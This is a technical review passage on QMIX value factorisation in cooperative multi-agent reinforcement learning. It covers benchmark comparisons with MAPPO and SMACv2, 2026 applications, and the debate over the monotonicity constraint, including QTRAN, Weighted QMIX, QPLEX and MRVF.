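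MAPPO, a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), posed a stronger challenge to QMIX. PPO adjusts a policy directly and limits how much it changes in each update. MAPPO trains the agents' policies using a central value function, as COMA does. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) tested MAPPO on 23 SMAC maps, including older ones outside the list of 14, with at most 10 million training steps. One version of MAPPO had a median win rate of at least 84% on every map. One version of QMIX scored above 92% on at least 15 maps, but its results on other maps included 81% and 40%. MAPPO's results showed that policy-gradient methods could do better than COMA's poor results in 2020 had suggested.

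Both approaches did well on every scenario, so SMAC could do little more to distinguish them. *SMACv2* (2022) identifies another problem, arguing that SMAC had too little randomness. The 2020 article lists randomness among SMAC's features, because the enemy's behaviour and the delay between shots vary. But if battles still unfold in much the same way each time, a team could win by memorising a sequence of actions, without responding to what it observes.

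*SMACv2* replaces the earlier scenarios with more random ones and checks them with an open-loop policy, which ignores the agents' observations. This policy failed on every map, even those where QMIX and MAPPO won often. High win rates on the new maps are therefore better evidence that agents react to what they observe.

QMIX generally outperformed MAPPO on these maps. It was clearly better in two scenarios with Protoss units (20 against 20, and 10 against 11), and final results elsewhere were similar. QMIX also needed less experience to reach its final results. However, its large replay buffer used a lot of memory, and *SMACv2* acknowledges that MAPPO might overtake it with more compute. MAPPO performed almost identically to IPPO, a version without the central state, whereas the state was very important for QMIX in the 2020 ablations. The state's value therefore seems to depend on the algorithm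 and the task.

### QMIX in 2026

Recent studies use QMIX both as a baseline and as a component of new methods. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) have agents send each other short messages, then combine the resulting utilities with either VDN's sum or QMIX's mixer. The messages improved QMIX's results on 2c_vs_64zg and MMM2, two of the three maps that accounted for most of its lead over VDN in 2020. In a separate hunting game, plain QMIX and VDN could not solve the versions with heavier penalties for attacking prey alone, where an agent's best action depends on whether a teammate joins in. The study uses the network sizes, replay buffer and learning rate from 2020, so its gains are over an old configuration of QMIX and might be smaller over a retuned one.

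Building control gives a less favourable picture. Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, trained agents to run heating and cooling in one simulated environment and tested them in others. They compared the standard algorithms with versions trained to expect the worst case among environments close to the training one. For one definition of "close", the change to QMIX's target is small:

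y = r + γ(1 − ρ) Q_tot(next step)

where ρ sets how far the environment may differ. In effect, the agents discount the future more heavily. The other definition uses total variation, a measure of the distance between probability distributions, and produced the robust scores below (normalised reward, averaged over five runs):

| Method | New season | New season and climate |
|---|---|---|
| VDN | 0.877 | 0.440 |
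| QMIX | 0.895 | 0.478 |
| QTRAN | 0.816 | 0.654 |
| Robust VDN | 0.898 | 0.627 |
| Robust QMIX | 0.916 | 0.520 |
| Robust QTRAN | 0.861 | 0.733 |

A ranking from StarCraft does not carry over to every task. QMIX leads when only the season changes. When the climate changes too, QTRAN does best, although it performed poorly in StarCraft, and robust QMIX comes last of the three robust methods. In that test, robust QMIX scores 0.042 higher than ordinary QMIX, a gain smaller than the standard error of either score.

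Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026), in *Cooperative EV Charging Assignment Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report a larger advantage. Six simulated charging stations each decide whether to accept a vehicle. QMIX accepted 94.0% of requests and independent Q-learning 72.4%, and QMIX did better in all five runs. These averages cover the whole of training, so they reflect learning speed as well as the quality of the final decisions. The methods also differ in more than the mixer, because QMIX uses neural networks while the independent learners use tables over 1,152 possible local states. Moumni and colleagues attribute most of the gain to centralised training, but that remains uncertain without a neural-network version of the independent learners.

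*Agent Q-Mix*, from April 2026, applies the mixer in the setting furthest from its original use. Its agents are language models that answer questions in mathematics, coding and general reasoning, and QMIX learns how they should communicate. In each of two or three rounds, each of three agents picks one of six actions: work alone, broadcast to everyone, query one teammate, collect everyone's answers, pass its work on for checking, or debate with a partner. These choices determine which agents exchange messages. A final model call combines the answers. The reward favours correct answers and subtracts a small penalty for the amount of text used. With the open model GPT-OSS:120B, full accuracy adds 1.25 to the reward and the penalty never exceeds 0.10.

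The baselines were a single model, a fixed debate format, six methods that adapt the communication pattern, and four general frameworks for running teams of agents. These are average accuracies over seven benchmarks, in per cent:

| Method | GPT-OSS:120B | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 48.73 | 52.67 |
| Fixed debate | 55.46 | 54.03 |
| Best adaptive method | 60.37 | 62.84 |
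| Best general framework | 68.60 | 64.88 |
| Agent Q-Mix | 72.73 | 66.90 |

Agent Q-Mix also used far fewer tokens than most rival multi-agent methods. On the reasoning benchmark MMLU-Pro, it used 112,000, while other methods used between 471,000 and 2.71 million. But with GPT-OSS:120B, the framework AutoGen scored 70% on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, ahead of Agent Q-Mix at 60%. Several tests are small enough that a few questions can shift a score noticeably. The AIME gap is three problems out of 30. On 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, Agent Q-Mix's lead of 20.8% to 19.2% is four questions.

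Training was also limited to 15 example questions and 50 episodes per subject area. The ablations vary the number of agents, the training examples, the reward weights and the number of rounds, but none replaces QMIX's mixer with a plain sum or independent learners. The results therefore do not show how much the mixer adds, and the gains could come from the six communication actions or the network that encodes who is talking to whom.

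## Does the monotonicity constraint help or hurt?

The monotonicity constraint guarantees argmax consistency, but it prevents QMIX from exactly representing non-monotonic tasks, in which an agent's ranking of its actions depends on what its teammates do at the same moment. Some researchers have weakened or removed the constraint for this reason, while others have found that it helps agents learn.

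### Wrong values and wrong choices

Suppose two agents earn 8 if both choose B, 2 if both choose A, and 1 if they choose differently. Each agent should then copy its teammate. A monotonic function has to rank the actions the same way whatever the teammate does. If it ranks B higher, its value for A, A cannot exceed its values for A, B and B, A. The best fit, with all four outcomes counted equally, therefore averages the three low payoffs:

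| Joint action | True payoff | Best monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 2 | 4/3 |
| A, B | 1 | 4/3 |
| B, A | 1 | 4/3 |
| B, B | 8 | 8 |

Three of the four values are wrong, but the agents still choose B, B, and bootstrapping passes the correct 8 back to earlier steps.

A game with three actions causes more trouble:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 12 | −12 | −12 |
| **B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
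| **C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, trained QMIX on this game with epsilon-greedy exploration. Both agents learned utilities of about −5 for A and 0.1 for B and C, so the team earned 0 instead of 12.

If an agent's partner plays A with probability p, playing A earns 12p − 12(1 − p) = 24p − 12 on average, and any other action earns −12p. A looks worse whenever p is below 1/3, which is how often a partner choosing at random plays it. If one agent slightly prefers B or C early in training, A therefore looks worse to the other agent, which then plays A less often too. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. Once both agents prefer B and epsilon has fallen to 0.05, the learner receives about 118 penalties for every reward of 12.

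A monotonic function could have led the agents to the right choice here. One that assigns 12 to (A, A) and −6 to every other pair has a total squared error of 288. The function QMIX learned is off by 24 on (A, A), which alone adds a squared error of 576. QMIX did not learn the better fit because the agents did not try all the pairs equally often.

In other games, even the best monotonic fit ranks the wrong joint action first. Tao and colleagues give an example in which the reward is 8 for (A, A), 3 for (B, B), 5 for (C, C), −12 if only one agent chooses A, and 0 otherwise. The best monotonic fit ranks (C, C) first and has a total squared error of 326, while the best one that ranks (A, A) first has an error of 410.

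A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the reward. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) replaced the −12 in the first three-action game with −0.5, and QMIX then learned to choose A. With the smaller penalty, A looks better once the partner plays it more than one time in 26. This works only if the designer knows that the size of the penalty doesn't matter.

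### Four repairs

QTRAN learns an unconstrained joint value alongside a VDN-style sum of per-agent utilities. Each agent's highest-utility action forms its part of the proposed joint action. Training pushes the sum to equal the joint value for that joint action and to be at least as high as the joint value for all others. In the 12/−12 game, utilities of 6 for A and 0 for B and C meet both conditions. The sum is then 12 for (A, A), 6 where the true payoff is −12, and 0 where the true payoff is 0. Utilities that are highest for B cannot meet both conditions, because (B, B) would need the highest sum, but its sum would have to be 0 while the sum for (A, A) would have to be at least 12.

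Enforcing these conditions for every joint action takes too much computation, so QTRAN uses penalties in the loss instead. It recovered all the payoffs of the 12/−12 game in tests by Hu, Cui and colleagues, but it has done poorly on StarCraft.

MAVEN, by Mahajan and colleagues (2019), changes how the team explores. At the start of each episode, a higher-level policy picks the value of a shared variable that all the agents' utilities depend on. An extra term in the loss rewards the team for behaving differently under different values. The agents can then commit to one joint strategy for a whole episode, whereas under epsilon-greedy exploration they deviate separately and rarely try the same unusual action together. MAVEN improved substantially on QMIX in some SMAC scenarios. It needs communication at the first time step so that every agent knows the variable's value.

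Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, kept the monotonic mixer but changed which errors matter most. Three of the four had also worked on QMIX. Their method trains a second, unconstrained network, Q̂, and uses it in the target:

y = r + γ Q̂(s′, τ′, u*)

where u* is the joint action the agents would choose under the monotonic Q_tot. In the "optimistic" version, an error counts fully if Q_tot is below the target and is multiplied by a smaller weight α otherwise. An underestimated joint action might be the best one, so the learner gives priority to getting its value right.

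Weighting can change the choice in the game with payoffs of 8, 3 and 5. If the error on the best joint action counts fully and all other errors count one tenth, the fit that favours C, C now has an error of 263, and the fit that favours A, A has an error of 41. Rashid and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, the best joint action always gets the highest value if α, the weight on the other errors, is small enough.

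The researchers tested Weighted QMIX on a hunting task with eight agents, in which two must capture a prey together and the team loses 2 points if one tries alone. Weighted QMIX solved the task faster than QTRAN, and QMIX failed to solve it. Neither the weights nor the second network was enough alone. On the StarCraft map corridor, however, Weighted QMIX did worse than QMIX until the researchers redesigned the second network.

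QPLEX, which Wang, Ren and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds argmax consistency into the formula for Q_tot. In a simplified form:

Q_tot = Σ max Q_a + Σ w_a(τ, u) (Q_a − max Q_a)

The first sum adds each agent's highest utility. The second subtracts a penalty for each agent that takes a lower-utility action. The weights w_a cannot be negative, so no joint action can have a higher value than the one that combines each agent's highest-utility action. Because the weights depend on the joint action, QPLEX can represent any argmax-consistent values. In the 12/−12 game, suppose each agent has a utility of 6 for A and 5 for B and C. For the joint action (A, B), a weight of 24 on the agent that picks B gives the correct value of 12 − 24 = −12. For (B, B), a weight of 6 on each agent gives the correct value of 12 − 6 − 6 = 0.

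QPLEX also failed on the hunting task in Rashid and colleagues' tests, although its formula imposes no such limit on the values, so an algorithm that can represent the right values may still fail to learn them.

### The case for keeping the constraint

Papers on these and similar methods reported better StarCraft results than QMIX's. Hu, Harding and colleagues noticed that the programs also differed in their optimisers, network sizes and exploration schedules, so they tuned QMIX separately for each map. These are the best median win rates, in per cent, on the maps where tuning made the most difference:

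| Map | QMIX before tuning | QMIX tuned for the map |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | 0 | 100 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0 | 93 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 | 93 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 56 | 100 |

Much of the gain on corridor came from replacing the optimiser RMSprop with Adam while running eight battles in parallel. On 6h_vs_8z, lowering epsilon over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 added 38 percentage points, but lowering it over a million steps made learning collapse. QMIX had the same mixer when it failed on these maps, so the monotonicity constraint did not cause those failures.

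For a fairer comparison, the researchers searched for one general configuration per algorithm, using the maps 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. They then tested the algorithms on nine hard StarCraft maps and a hunting task. The overall averages below include the hunting task, with its score converted to a percentage:

| Method | Overall average | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | Average of the other eight maps |
|---|---|---|---|
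| QMIX | 94.9 | 75 | 96.8 |
| QPLEX | 92.5 | 68 | 94.9 |
| VDN | 91.2 | 43 | 96.4 |
| Weighted QMIX | 90.5 | 56 | 94.0 |

Hu, Harding and colleagues conclude that performance falls as the constraint gets weaker, but the table only modestly supports this. VDN has the strictest constraint of the four but comes third, and it almost ties with QMIX once 3s5z_vs_3s6z is left out. Weighted QMIX and VDN also used QMIX's settings, which may not have suited them. Still, the extra flexibility of QPLEX and Weighted QMIX brought no advantage on these tasks.

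A more direct test removed the absolute values from the mixing networks of two actor-critic methods, RIIT and VMIX. In these methods, the mixer only evaluates the agents' policies and does not have to identify the best joint action, so both methods still work without the constraint. Both learned more slowly without it, so the constraint can help even where argmax consistency isn't needed, at least on the StarCraft maps and the hunting task in these tests.

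### Are cooperative tasks monotonic?

Hu, Harding and colleagues explain these results by arguing that "purely cooperative" tasks are monotonic. They define a task as purely cooperative if every state has some group of agents whose rising utilities raise Q_tot while the other utilities stay fixed, and if no pair of agents is "competitive", meaning that one agent's utility falls when the other's rises. They argue that if Q_tot fell when one agent's utility rose, another agent's utility must have fallen, which would make the pair competitive.

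This argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. The first part of the definition already requires monotonicity for some of the agents. For the rest, the proof relies on a misreading of the slope of Q_tot with respect to one agent's utility. That slope is defined with the other utilities held fixed, so a negative slope does not imply that another utility fell. The definition also depends on the utilities an algorithm learns, so nobody can use it to classify a task in advance. It even excludes the 12/−12 game, which is fully cooperative in the usual sense because both agents always receive the same reward.

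There are better reasons to think the constraint suits StarCraft. Tao and colleagues calculate that on 3s_vs_5z, damage to enemies provides 750 of the 1,000 points a team can earn. In a single step, an agent's action changes only its own share of the damage, so a small departure from the best joint action rarely causes a large loss.

The paper also models two agents choosing among three enemies, one of which, A, is slightly weaker. Attacking the same enemy earns about 2, attacking different enemies earns about 1, and attacking A adds 0.1 per agent. The task is non-monotonic because an agent should attack B, not A, if its teammate attacks B. But if the teammate picks at random from its four actions (attacking one of the three enemies or not attacking), attacking A earns 0.875 on average and attacking B earns 0.775. Attacking A is also part of the best joint action, so a monotonic mixer can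 find that joint action. In the 12/−12 game, by contrast, the penalties make the best action look bad.

### Removing the constraint

Hu, Cui and colleagues challenged the constraint in a November 2025 paper, accepted for oral presentation at AAAI 2026. They removed the absolute values from QMIX's mixer and asked whether learning alone could produce argmax consistency.

An unconstrained mixer can fit every payoff perfectly while the agents still choose badly. In the 12/−12 game, for example, both agents might rank A below B while the mixer reverses the ranking and correctly values (A, A) at 12. If the agents explore uniformly at random, the loss is zero, so training doesn't correct their choices. By the paper's main theorem, such solutions are unstable when exploration is nearly greedy, and learning moves away from them towards consistent ones.

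The analysis covers a single state with fixed, known payoffs, so it leaves out bootstrapping. It assumes one best joint action, a unique highest-utility action for each agent and a sufficiently flexible mixer. It also replaces epsilon-greedy exploration with a smooth rule that nearly always picks the highest-utility action.

Even under these assumptions, the instability theorem cannot be right as stated. The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors, so it is never negative, and it is zero at all the solutions in question. These solutions are therefore minima and cannot be the unstable saddle points the theorem describes, because the loss falls in some direction from a saddle point. The proof also assumes that the payoff rises when one agent switches to its part of the best joint action. This is false in the 12/−12 game, where switching from B, B to A, B lowers the payoff from 0 to −12.

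The case for removing the constraint therefore depends on the experiments. In the 12/−12 game, the unconstrained mixer learned every payoff correctly and the agents chose A. It also found the best pair, worth 12, in a second game where QMIX reached only 10. Both games last one step, so the target is the reward, and differences in bootstrapping cannot explain the results.

For the StarCraft and football experiments, Hu, Cui and colleagues changed more than the mixer. The usual target is unreliable without argmax consistency, so they used the value of the next joint action the team actually took (SARSA) and averaged targets computed over different numbers of steps ahead. They also added a reward for visiting unfamiliar states. The full method beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three StarCraft maps and three football tasks.

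Their appendix tests these changes separately. QMIX did very poorly on 3s5z_vs_3s6z with only the constraint removed, and the researchers acknowledge that the constraint helps in most cases. Adding the new target or the exploration reward to ordinary QMIX did not consistently improve it. The benefit therefore came from combining an unconstrained mixer with changes that suit it. However, the combination learned slightly more slowly than QMIX on MMM2 and took longer to reach a similar win rate on 5m_vs_6m.

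The comparison may also understate what QMIX can do. The researchers tried a longer exploration schedule, the exploration reward and the SARSA target with QMIX, but reported no wider search of its settings. Two of their three main StarCraft maps were corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where tuning had raised QMIX's win rates to 100% and 93% in 2021. The new method still needs to be tested against a QMIX tuned that thoroughly.

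### Settling on a worse action

In April 2026, Tao and colleagues offered another explanation for why more flexible methods often disappoint. They start from the joint action the agents currently prefer, which affects the data the team collects and, in some methods, the weights in the loss. They then work out the best fit under those conditions. If the agents would still prefer the same joint action after that fit, it is a stable point, and learning can end there even if a better joint action exists.

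QPLEX can have several stable points that are worse than the best joint action. In Weighted QMIX, the best joint action can be unstable for every α. This can happen even when that action has the highest Q_tot, because the agents may choose another joint action with the same value.

In the hunting task, QMIX's success depends on how its agents explore. When the agents rarely try to capture prey, two of them almost never try together, so QMIX can badly undervalue joint captures and still have very little error. With a penalty of 2 for a lone attempt, QMIX failed on its usual exploration schedule but learned to capture prey when epsilon decreased over a million steps. With a penalty of 5, it failed even when its agents acted at random throughout training. More exploration can also hurt QMIX. In tests by Rashid and colleagues, the same million-step schedule stopped it from solving the StarCraft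 map bane_vs_bane.

As a remedy, Tao and colleagues propose multi-round value factorisation (MRVF), which lets the agents revise their choice before acting. The first round works much like QMIX. In later rounds, the target for each joint action is its improvement over the previous choice, or zero if it is no better. In the game with payoffs of 8, 3 and 5, suppose the first round selects (C, C), with a payoff of 5. The second-round target is then 3 for (A, A) and 0 for everything else. These targets are monotonic, so the mixer can find the best pair.

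MRVF did best on the hunting task with penalties of 2 and 5, and the other methods earned close to nothing at 5. On StarCraft, it was best or nearly best in six scenarios, compared with three for QMIX, but the two were close on 6h_vs_8z and SMACv2. MRVF's agents must share their choices between rounds when they act, and a joint value network determines when the rounds stop, so execution is no longer fully decentralised, as it is in QMIX.
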